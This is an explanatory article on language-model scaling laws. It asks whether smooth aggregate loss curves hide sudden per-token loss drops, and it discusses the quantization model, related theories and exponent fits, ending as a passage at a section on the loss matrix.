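# Sudden loss drops on individual tokens beneath smooth language model scaling laws

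## What does it mean for one token's loss to drop suddenly while the average falls smoothly?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token at a time. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Given a document up to some point, the model assigns every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

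"Token" can mean either a vocabulary entry or one occurrence of it in a text. Here it means an occurrence, such as the word "Paris" at position 212 of a particular article, which the model has to predict from the 211 tokens before it. Measuring how well progressively larger models predict that occurrence gives a curve for a single token.

The height of the curve is the loss, $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with the base-2 logarithm (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

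| Probability given to the actual next token | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (a uniform guess over a vocabulary that size) | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| 1 in 256 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 1 in 2 (an even choice between two candidates) | 0.69 | 1 |
| 93% | 0.07 | 0.1 |

Because loss is logarithmic, it can fall without any noticeable change in the model's answers. Raising the right token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 lowers its loss by 3.3 bits, as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, but at 1 in 1,000 the model would still almost never produce that token. Also, the loss on many tokens can never reach zero. For example, no amount of training can make the next word certain after "My sister's name is".

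The aggregate loss is just the mean of these numbers over a large held-out text, meaning text that the model did not train on. With $n$ tokens, and $a$ standing for the scale of the model or its training,

$$L(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(a).$$

### The smooth curve

When researchers plot $L$ against scale, they usually get something close to a power law:

$$L(a) = E + k\,a^{-\alpha}.$$

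$E$ is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. Subtracting $E$ and taking logarithms gives $\log(L - E) = \log k - \alpha \log a$, a straight line of slope $-\alpha$ on logarithmic axes. Each doubling of scale therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining excess loss, $L - E$. Nobody has proved that language models must behave this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

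Kaplan and colleagues made these curves famous. They trained transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a remarkably straight line on log-log axes. They fitted power laws with no floor term, but noted that the trend had to flatten out eventually. Their exponent for model size was only 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

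Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted over 400 models with a formula that includes the floor, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly wanted to know how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into bigger models, but Hoffmann's group found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by building Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94 nats, which is a quarter of a nat above the floor.

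### Three things "scale" can mean

Loss can be plotted against model size, amount of training data, or training steps (a step is one update of the parameters). For model size, researchers train a series of separate models. For data, they train the same model several times on different amounts of text. For steps, they need only a single run, provided they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

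Data and steps are slightly different axes, even in a run that never repeats its text, where every step brings in fresh data. Developers normally lower the learning rate (the size of each update) toward the end of a run, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that a checkpoint from partway through a long run has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was meant to end at that point. So a token's loss curve over checkpoints can differ from its curve over finished models that saw the same amounts of text.

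Model size is also hard to separate from data, because developers often train larger models on more of it. The Pythia models from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, are popular in this field partly because they avoid this problem. Every size trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so two checkpoints at the same step have seen equal amounts of text. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that, across five Pythia sizes, the number of neurons of a certain type followed a power law in model size once training was well underway, but nothing comparable appeared when size stayed fixed and the data grew. Similarly, a drop in a token's loss that appears as one of these two factors grows may not appear as the other does.

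Finally, the seed sets the random starting point of a training run. Comparing two runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is luck. If one token's loss drops suddenly at step 20,000 in one run but falls gradually in the next, we can infer little about the token from the sudden drop.

### The apparent contradiction

Although mean loss fell smoothly with scale, researchers saw sudden improvements when they tested particular skills. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the small models. They collected dozens of cases, including arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, where GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model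 family, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation and then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues had described the puzzle a few months earlier in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), using three-digit addition as an example. Accuracy was under 1% for every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion, and 80% at 175 billion. They explained that any specific task is a very small part of everything a model predicts, so it can change quickly while the whole changes slowly, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages do. Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated this in 2020, when they compared it to economic growth, where the particular inventions behind the growth can't be seen in the smooth total.

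But a benchmark score differs from a token's loss because it averages over many questions and often gives no credit for a partly right answer. Wei and colleagues checked six of their emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where accuracy was still flat. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of emergence is a product of the metric. Per-token loss doesn't use all-or-nothing scoring, so such scoring can't be the reason when a token's loss falls from one plateau to a lower one within a narrow range of scale.

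### Why the mean doesn't show it

Suppose the held-out text has 10 million tokens, which is about how many Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used when they recorded losses token by token in Pythia models. One of those tokens falls from 8 bits to 0.1. The model has gone from giving the right answer one chance in 256 to being 93% sure of it, about as complete a change as one could ask for. The mean moves by

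$$\frac{8 - 0.1}{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000008 \text{ bits}.$$

A change that small would be invisible on a plot. A larger case is a whole class of tokens that depend on the same piece of knowledge and whose losses all drop together. If the class makes up one token in 10,000, it appears about once every 7,000 words, at 1.4 tokens per word. The mean then falls by $7.9/10{,}000$, or about 0.0008 bits. On Kaplan and colleagues' fit, doubling model size reduces the loss by 5%, which is 0.15 bits if the mean is 3 bits. The drop from this class is about half a percent of that. A model could therefore go from very poor to nearly perfect at predicting these tokens without visibly changing the aggregate curve.

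If the entire 0.15 bits came from drops of this size, 1.9% of all tokens, or 190,000 of the 10 million, would have to drop during that one doubling. Although each drop barely changes the average, the aggregate curve would have an obvious step if they all happened at the same point. So if sudden drops do make up the smooth curve, they have to happen at many different scales.

We can't determine from the smooth average whether individual tokens' losses drop suddenly. Suppose every token followed its own power law, $\ell_i(a) = e_i + k_i a^{-\alpha}$, with a common exponent. The mean would then be $\bar{e} + \bar{k}a^{-\alpha}$, which is also a power law. Since sudden and gradual drops can produce the same average, we can only distinguish them by looking at individual tokens.

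### Nanda's conjecture

Neel Nanda's August 2022 blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, contains a clear early statement of the idea that the smooth curve is made up of many sudden changes. Nanda was studying small transformers on toy problems such as modular addition. ("Grokking" is when a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later and rather abruptly, starts getting unseen examples right.) Nanda used "phase change" for a reverse-S shape in a loss curve, where the loss plateaus or improves slowly, then falls rapidly, then levels off. Several of the toy tasks produced one, and five-digit addition produced a separate phase change for each digit of the answer.

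Nanda's explanation starts from circuits, which are groups of network components that carry out a computation together. If a component is useful only in combination with others, training improves it slowly while the others are still crude. As each component improves, the others become more useful and training improves them faster, so the circuit forms at an accelerating rate. A large model contains many circuits, which presumably form at different times. Nanda therefore predicted that the overall loss curve looks smooth but is the sum of many tiny phase changes, and suggested that scaling laws might follow from the statistical distribution of circuits.

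Nanda labeled all this as speculation, and for large models it was, since the direct evidence came mostly from toy problems that need only one or a few circuits. The conjecture is also about circuits forming over the course of training, not about the loss on individual tokens. If predicting a token depends on twenty circuits that form at different times, that token's loss could fall gradually even though each circuit formed suddenly.

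### Three claims that need separate evidence

It is easy to slide from "some tokens drop suddenly" to "most tokens drop suddenly" to "the power law is made of sudden drops."

A few good examples are enough to show that some tokens' loss drops suddenly, as long as the drops reappear when someone repeats the training run with another seed. Michaud and colleagues found tokens whose loss falls at one particular model size, and few people dispute that such curves occur.

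Researchers disagree about whether most tokens behave like this. Michaud and colleagues interpret their curves as showing that the typical token improves at several different scales. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical token as having one localized fall with a plateau on either side. A description could also be true of most tokens without accounting for most of the loss. Michaud and colleagues found that losses close to zero are by far the most common but contribute very little to the mean, which comes largely from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits.

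The claim about the power law is stronger in a different way, because it is about what gives the aggregate curve its shape. Wang and colleagues consider three possible sources: the general dynamics of training, such as optimization and noise; individual tokens that each follow a power law; or different tokens being learned at different points along the axis. They argue for the last. This could be right even if the typical token improves in four or five small steps, since the mean adds up the steps regardless of which token each belongs to. It could also be wrong even if nearly every token drops suddenly, for example if the curve gets its shape from later drops being smaller rather than rarer.

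Predicting the right exponent doesn't show whether individual tokens' losses drop suddenly either. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two measurements on the text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. The formula has no free parameters, and it matches the scaling measured in GPT-2 and LLaMA style models on two datasets. Neither measurement involves the shape of any single token's curve. Sudden drops add up to a power law only if they are spread over scale in the right proportions, and Michaud and colleagues' quantization model tries to explain why they would be.

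## How can many sudden drops add up to a smooth power law?

Michaud and colleagues start from the idea that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces. They call each piece a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. A quantum might be the ability to retrieve one fact, or an algorithm such as adding two numbers. Their Quantization Hypothesis has three parts:

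1. Predicting text requires a long list of separate quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Scaling up just takes the network further down the same list.
3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. (The use frequency of a quantum is the share of tokens on which it improves prediction.)

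The discreteness gives the sudden drops, and the power law in the frequencies makes them add up to a smooth curve.

### Adding up the drops

Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The $k$th has use frequency

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $\zeta(\alpha+1) = 1 + 2^{-(\alpha+1)} + 3^{-(\alpha+1)} + \dots$ is the constant that makes the frequencies sum to 1. Michaud and colleagues assume for this calculation that every token depends on exactly one quantum. They call such tokens monogenic, like a trait that depends on a single gene. They also assume that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every quantum.

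A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta has loss $a$ on the tokens that use them and loss $b$ on all the others. Its mean loss is therefore $a$, plus $b-a$ times the total frequency of the quanta it hasn't learned. Replacing the sum over those quanta with an integral gives

$$L_n - a = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The excess loss is therefore a power law in the number of quanta learned, and $a$ corresponds to the floor $E$. The exponent is $\alpha$ rather than $\alpha+1$ because the excess depends on the total frequency of all the quanta not yet learned. As more quanta are learned, this total shrinks more slowly than the frequency of the next quantum in the list.

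For example, if $\alpha = 0.5$ and each quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by 1 bit, then $\zeta(1.5) \approx 2.61$ and the excess is about $0.77/\sqrt{n}$ bits.

| Quanta learned | Excess loss (bits) | Removed by the next quantum (bits) | Share of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.010 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.077 | 0.0004 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 0.038 | 0.00005 | 0.1% |

When the network learns the 101st quantum, the loss on tokens that use it falls by a full bit, but the mean loss falls by only about 0.0004 bits. After $n$ quanta, the next one removes roughly $\alpha/n$ of the remaining excess loss, so the curve gets smoother as the network learns more. The first quantum in this example applies to 38% of all tokens, so learning it would put an obvious step at the start of the aggregate curve.

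The power law doesn't depend much on every quantum reducing the loss by the same amount. Michaud and colleagues also consider a network that starts with a context-free guess based on frequency. Its loss on the $k$th quantum's tokens is $-\log p_k$ before it learns that quantum and zero afterward, so learning a rare quantum reduces the loss on its tokens more than learning a common one does. The excess loss then gains a term proportional to $n^{-\alpha}\log n$, which bends the line slightly on log-log axes.

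The result depends heavily on the frequencies, though. If 1,000 quanta were all equally common, each would remove a thousandth of the original excess, which would fall in a straight line to zero. The model produces a power law in the loss because it assumes one in the frequencies. That assumption has some basis, since word frequencies in text follow a power law (Zipf's law), but nobody can count quanta the way one can count words.

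### From quanta to parameters and data

Researchers measure loss against parameters and data, so the theory has to specify how many quanta a network can learn with a given amount of each. Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$. A network with $N$ parameters has room for $n \approx N/C$ quanta, and its excess loss is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, so the exponent for parameters is $\alpha_N = \alpha$.

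For data, they assume that a network needs to see some threshold number of examples, $\tau$, before it learns a quantum. A training set of $D$ tokens contains about $Dp_k$ examples of the $k$th quantum. The last quantum the network can learn is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$, and since $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$,

$$n \propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha} \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

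The exponent for data is therefore $\alpha_D = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is always smaller than $\alpha_N$. This derivation is for a fixed training set that the network goes through many times. When every example is new, the limit is how long training lasts, and the exponent is the same if we assume that learning a quantum takes a number of steps proportional to $1/p_k$.

In the example with $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the excess means going from 100 quanta to 400, which takes 4 times the parameters. It takes 8 times the data, because the 400th quantum is one-eighth as common as the 100th, so the text has to be 8 times as long to contain the same number of examples of it. For any $\alpha$, the multiple for data is twice the multiple for parameters. Both multiples are much larger for language models. With $\alpha = 0.083$, the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for model size in Pythia,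 halving the excess would take about 4,200 times the parameters or 8,500 times the data.

Michaud and colleagues name Hutter as arguably the closest forerunner. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had derived the same data exponent for a learner that does nothing but memorize. Each example has one feature, drawn from an infinite list, and the feature determines the correct label. The learner stores every example and answers correctly only if the feature has come up before. After $D$ examples, its expected error is

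$$\sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^D,$$

because it goes wrong on feature $k$ if that feature comes up now (probability $p_k$) and was absent from all $D$ earlier examples (probability $(1-p_k)^D$). With Zipf-distributed features this falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. At any moment most of the error comes from features with frequencies around $1/D$, since the learner has already seen the commoner ones and the rarer ones seldom come up.

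Hutter made the list infinite to account for the small exponents measured for large networks. The error of a model with a fixed, finite set of parameters and more than enough data normally falls faster, as $D^{-1/2}$ or $D^{-1}$, depending on the loss function. Hutter conjectured that any explanation of the smaller exponents needs data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something left to learn. A power law in this setup doesn't require Zipf's law. Exponentially decaying frequencies also produce one, but with an exponent of 1, far steeper than most experiments show.

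Michaud and colleagues add model size, real networks, and a threshold well above one example. The threshold matters because in Hutter's version a single lucky example is enough, which makes the curve from any one run noisy.

Some data has a structure that produces no power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's model with the Random Hierarchy Model, in which grammar-like rules generate the data level by level. In the basic version, all rules are equally likely and the learning curve is a single S-shape. The drop comes at a training-set size that grows exponentially with the number of levels, and deep convolutional networks behave as predicted. So when the rules are equally common, the aggregate curve can have the kind of sudden drop that the quantization model predicts only for individual components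 of the loss.

### A task built to fit the model

Michaud and colleagues tested whether real networks could scale in this way by building a task out of discrete skills. They started with sparse parity, where the network receives a string of bits and must predict whether a particular few of them contain an odd or even number of 1s, without being told which bits matter. Parity is a good choice because knowing only some of the relevant bits, such as two out of three, allows no better accuracy than random guessing.

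Their "multitask" version has 500 such problems, each with its own set of three relevant bits out of 100. Another 500 bits, exactly one of which is on, indicate which problem to solve. The problems' frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common problem comes up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

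The mean loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, steps and data. The loss on individual problems stayed on a plateau and then dropped, though the plateau can conceal progress inside the network. The networks learned the problems roughly in order of frequency. This shows that sudden drops can add up to a smooth curve in an actual neural network, but it is much weaker evidence about language, because the experimenters built the discreteness and the power law into the experiment.

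Even on this custom-made task, the exponents didn't quite match:

- For training steps, theory predicted 0.29 and the measured exponent was about 0.45. Learning time turned out to be proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$, so the networks learned rare problems sooner than expected.
- For parameters, the exponent was below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large. Michaud and colleagues suggest that model size might affect optimization as well as capacity.
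- For data, the exponent was well above the prediction when $\alpha$ was small. They suspect their practice of stopping each run when the mean test loss was lowest, which was before the network had learned everything it could. If they counted problems learned after that point, the number learned grew approximately as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, as predicted.

The faster learning of rare problems explains only part of the gap between the predicted exponent for training steps, 0.29, and the measured one, 0.45. Using a learning time proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$ in the derivation gives an exponent of $0.4/(0.81 \times 1.4) \approx 0.35$, which closes less than half of the gap. The finite number of quanta could explain another part. The formula assumes infinitely many, and with only 500, the excess loss falls toward zero faster than a power law as the network nears the end of the list.

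### A version that can be solved exactly

The quantization model just assumes that networks learn each skill abruptly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) supplies a mechanism, using the same parity task. Its simplified learner has a built-in function that gives the right answer to each parity problem, so it only has to learn how strongly to use each function. That strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, $a_k b_k$, much as a signal through a two-layer network is multiplied by a weight in each layer.

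The product is what causes the plateau. The training update to $a_k$ is proportional to $b_k$, and vice versa, so when both are small neither changes much. As one grows, it speeds up the other. If $R_k$ is the strength of skill $k$, $S$ its target value, $\eta$ the learning rate and $T$ the training time, then with unlimited data

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta\,p_k S\,T}}.$$

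This is an S-shaped curve. The smaller the initial strength $R_k(0)$, the longer the plateau compared with the rise. The frequency $p_k$ appears only in the product $p_k T$, so a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly.

Because the skills don't interact, Nam and colleagues could add up their losses to prove the scaling laws, including the constants in front. They found the same exponents as Michaud and colleagues: $\alpha$ for parameters and $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ for both data and time. They also derived an exponent for computation, which they define as $N \times T$. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when the network trains just long enough to learn the last skill it has room for, which takes time proportional to $N^{\alpha+1}$. Computation is then proportional to $N^{\alpha+2}$, so the loss falls as computation to the power $-\alpha/(\alpha+2)$.

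Real networks learn more slowly because they have to discover the parity functions. Nam and colleagues corrected for this with one constant for each scale axis, which they set by observing a network learn a single skill. That network needed about 800 examples to learn the skill and 4 hidden neurons to represent it. With those constants fixed, the model predicted fairly well when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills with different frequencies. In a small transformer, too, the time at which a skill emerged was proportional to $k^{\alpha+1}$, that is, to $1/p_k$.

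The networks began to learn each skill at about the time the model predicted but took longer to finish. Nam and colleagues attribute the delay to the network using several hidden neurons to compute one parity function. Each neuron has its own S-shaped learning curve, and the slower neurons delay the end of learning. So even a skill that is indivisible by construction has several parts inside the network, which learns them at different speeds. Unlike the model, the networks also occasionally used their few neurons for a rare skill instead of a common one.

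These results make the quantization model a coherent explanation of how scaling laws could arise, but neither they nor the shape of the aggregate curve can show that language model scaling laws arise that way.

### The argument doesn't run backwards

Suppose that no token ever has a sudden drop. The excess loss on each one decays gradually as $e^{-rt}$, where $t$ is the amount of training and the rate $r$ differs between tokens. Let the rates lie between 0 and 1 with probability density $\alpha r^{\alpha-1}$, which for $\alpha < 1$ means that slow tokens are more common than fast ones. The average over all tokens is

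$$\int_0^1 \alpha r^{\alpha-1} e^{-rt}\,dr \approx \Gamma(\alpha+1)\,t^{-\alpha}$$

once $t$ is large, where $\Gamma(\alpha+1)$ is a constant close to 1. This is a power law. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average excess is 0.089 at $t = 100$ and 0.044 at $t = 400$, so it halves with every fourfold increase in training, just as it halved with every fourfold increase in quanta.

At time $t$, tokens with rates far above $1/t$ have almost finished improving, and tokens with rates far below $1/t$ have hardly started. These slow tokens are roughly a fraction $t^{-\alpha}$ of all tokens, and they make up most of the remaining loss. The total loss therefore follows roughly the same power law whether the loss on the tokens in between drops suddenly or gradually.

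The same point applies to the three models above. In each of them, the loss on the tokens that use quantum $k$ has the form $f(p_k t)$, where $f$ is some curve that falls from 1 to 0. For Michaud and colleagues $f$ is a vertical step. In Hutter's expected error it is a decaying exponential, and for Nam and colleagues it comes from the S-shaped curve. But if the frequencies follow the power law, then

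$$\sum_k p_k\, f(p_k t) \propto t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

for any of these choices. (To see this, replace the sum by an integral over $u = p_k$. The integrand becomes $u^{-1/(\alpha+1)} f(ut)$, and substituting $v = ut$ takes all the dependence on $t$ outside the integral.) The shape of $f$ changes only the constant in front. So the exponent carries no information about how sudden the individual drops are.

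A decaying exponential can also look like a drop on a logarithmic training axis, which scaling plots normally use. The curve is flat, then falls, then is flat again. The fall is broad, however, and reaching 90% of it takes about 22 times as much training as reaching 10%. On a linear axis, the curve has no initial plateau and falls fastest at the start. In the earlier example, where every token follows its own power law, there is no localized fall on either kind of axis.

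*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) models learning in general, whether by animals, people, factories or machines. In the model, a learner meets situations one at a time and either has or hasn't mastered each of them. If it masters every situation on first meeting it and never forgets, its expected failure rate is exactly Hutter's sum. The learning curve is then exponential if all situations are equally common, and a power law if their frequencies follow a power law. But Novikov also gets a power law with equally common situations, provided that the chance of mastering something new shrinks in the right way as the learner improves. Because different mechanisms can produce the same curve, Novikov concludes that you can't infer a learner's internal structure from its learning curve.

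### Explanations without discrete skills

Other theories of scaling don't involve discrete skills. The best known comes from approximation theory, the study of how well simple functions can imitate complicated ones. Suppose a network is trying to match a smooth function of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. A crude method is to divide the input space into a grid of boxes and store one value per box. If each box has width $\varepsilon$, there are $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ boxes, and the error is proportional to $\varepsilon$. With $N$ parameters, one per box, the error is therefore proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. As Hutter recounts, this is an old result, and better methods achieve $N^{-m/d}$ for functions whose first $m$ derivatives are bounded.

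A language model has so many inputs that using their number as $d$ would make the exponent practically zero. Sharma and Kaplan's *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022) instead uses the dimension of the much smaller region that the data occupy, estimated from the network's last hidden layer. A higher dimension means slower progress. In the grid example, halving the error takes $2^d$ times the parameters, or about 1,000 times for $d = 10$. Because the improvement comes from a finer grid everywhere, we would expect predictions to improve gradually across the board rather than one skill at a time.

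Michaud and colleagues mention another family of theories that is closer to their own. These theories describe kernel methods, a class of simpler learners, and break the error into a sum over patterns called eigenmodes, much as the quantization model uses a sum over quanta.

Cagnetta and colleagues, whose formula for the data exponent needs only two measurements on text, get there by asking how far back a model can usefully look. Let $s$ be the distance between two tokens. The correlation between them fades as $s^{-\beta}$. To detect it in a training set of $D$ tokens, a model has to distinguish it from sampling noise, which is proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. Setting the two equal gives the longest usable distance, $s^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$. Meanwhile, the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $s$ tokens, approaches its floor as $s^{-\gamma}$. Substituting $s^*$ gives

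$$L - L_\infty \propto (s^*)^{-\gamma} \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_D = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

More text lets the model use more distant context, which lowers the loss because distant context still carries some information. Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma$ at about 0.33 on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories, and 0.27 on Wikipedia articles. Their derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of any context within reach. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

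They also tested a more detailed prediction than the exponent. The loss curves for different context lengths $s$ look quite different, but the theory predicts that they should all fall on one curve after rescaling the loss by $s^{-\gamma}$ and the data by $s^{2\beta}$, and they do. A quantization model would probably need further assumptions about how quanta relate to distance to pass this test.

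Still, this theory is compatible with sudden drops. Each distance has its own data threshold, below which the model can't use tokens that far back. If predicting a name depends on a mention 80 tokens earlier, the loss on that name might well stay flat until the training set passes the threshold for that distance. But the theory only covers averages over all tokens at a given context length, so it doesn't settle whether the loss on individual tokens drops suddenly.

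There is also evidence that power-law scaling doesn't require power-law frequencies. Barkeshli and colleagues (2026), cited by Cagnetta and colleagues, found power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks on graphs, where the data have no explicit power-law structure. If scaling laws appear without power-law frequencies, finding a scaling law in language is weak evidence for the third quantization hypothesis.

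### Testing the exponents

The quantization model does make one prediction that the aggregate curves can test. Because $\alpha_N = \alpha$ and $\alpha_D = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$, the exponents for parameters and data should satisfy

$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha_N}{\alpha_N + 1}.$$

The Chinchilla formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The data exponent is reasonably close to the predicted 0.25, and Michaud and colleagues noted that the formula's exponents fit their relation somewhat better than they fit other theories' prediction of equal exponents.

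But the match may not hold under a better fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and refitted the same formula, getting exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The data exponent is now larger, which the quantization model doesn't allow.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more fits in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, which studies training with plenty of computing power but limited text. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, making many passes over 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The threshold argument for data was made for this kind of repeated training. They also analyzed a similar set of models from Kim and colleagues.

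| Fit | $\alpha_N$ | $\alpha_D$ predicted | $\alpha_D$ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same data | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Xu and colleagues, own models | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Xu and colleagues, Kim's models | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Michaud and colleagues, Pythia (training steps) | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |

In four of the five rows the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent, as the model predicts, but none of them matches the prediction precisely. The measurements are also imprecise. When Xu and colleagues left out the five models with the most data, their data exponent fell from 0.29 to 0.19. The Pythia figures come from checkpoints within a run, not from finished models. Michaud and colleagues concluded that exponents from a range of earlier studies were too messy to support or contradict the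 model, and the newer fits haven't changed that.

### Testing a joint law

A stronger test is how parameters and data jointly affect the loss. The Chinchilla formula adds a separate term for each, so cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise the loss by the same amount for every model size. Xu and colleagues found that the increase depends on model size. Under their best-fitting formula, it is about 0.26 nats for the smallest model and about 0.44 for the largest. This makes sense, since a small model lacks the capacity to make full use of the extra text.

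In the quantization model, parameters and data both limit the same thing, the number of quanta learned. The 2023 version treats them as separate bottlenecks, so whichever is tighter sets the number. In the 2026 essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud proposed a joint law. The form that Xu and colleagues tested has two steps:

$$\frac{1}{n} = A\,N^{-1} + B\,U^{-1/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L = E + n^{-\alpha}.$$

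Here $U$ is the number of different tokens in the training set, and $n$ is the number of quanta learned, up to a constant factor. The excess loss is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ with unlimited data and to $U^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ with unlimited parameters, so the formula fixes the relation between the two exponents.

Xu and colleagues compared this with the Chinchilla formula and with one from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) that gives repeated tokens less weight. They also proposed SoftQ, a variant of the quanta law with an extra constant $\rho$ that controls how sharply the limiting factor shifts from parameters to data. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the quanta law. The table shows each formula's typical (root-mean-square) error in nats. For the middle column of errors, they fitted the formulas to models trained on up to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million.

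| Formula | Constants to fit | Own models | Predicting 400 million tokens | Kim's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law has about half the error of the Chinchilla formula, uses one fewer constant, and does well on models that were left out of the fit. This is the best quantitative evidence for the quantization model from aggregate losses, although by current standards the models were small and trained on very little text.

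The fitted constants are less encouraging. If $\alpha$ describes how often text requires different skills, it ought to be similar for similar kinds of text. It was 0.14 for Xu and colleagues' own models and 0.50 for Kim's, although both groups drew their training text from the same collection of web pages. The floor $E$ was 0.23 nats in one case and 2.3 in the other. In the fit without the 400-million-token models it was essentially zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough data could predict text perfectly. Over such a narrow range of scales, a change in one constant can be offset by changes in the others, so a formula can predict losses well even when its constants mean very little.

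The formula's success also doesn't depend on skills being discrete. The formula requires the excess loss to be a power of a single quantity that parameters and data both limit, and that quantity could be continuous, like the fineness of a grid. Kaplan and colleagues used such a joint formula in 2020 without assuming quanta. With $\rho = 1 + \alpha$ and no floor, SoftQ takes the same form, except that Kaplan and colleagues left the two exponents free.

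## How are tokens with sudden drops located?

Since the aggregate curve can't show whether individual losses drop suddenly, researchers have to examine tokens separately. There are far too many to inspect by eye, so they work in four steps:

1. Choose a series of models, or of checkpoints from one run, with the same tokenizer and, as far as possible, the same training data in the same order.
2. Run all of them on the same held-out text and record the loss on every token.
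3. Store the losses in a matrix with one row per token and one column per model or checkpoint.
4. Apply a rule that decides which rows contain a sudden drop.

The choice of models limits which drops are visible, and the choice of rule settles what counts as sudden.

### The loss matrix

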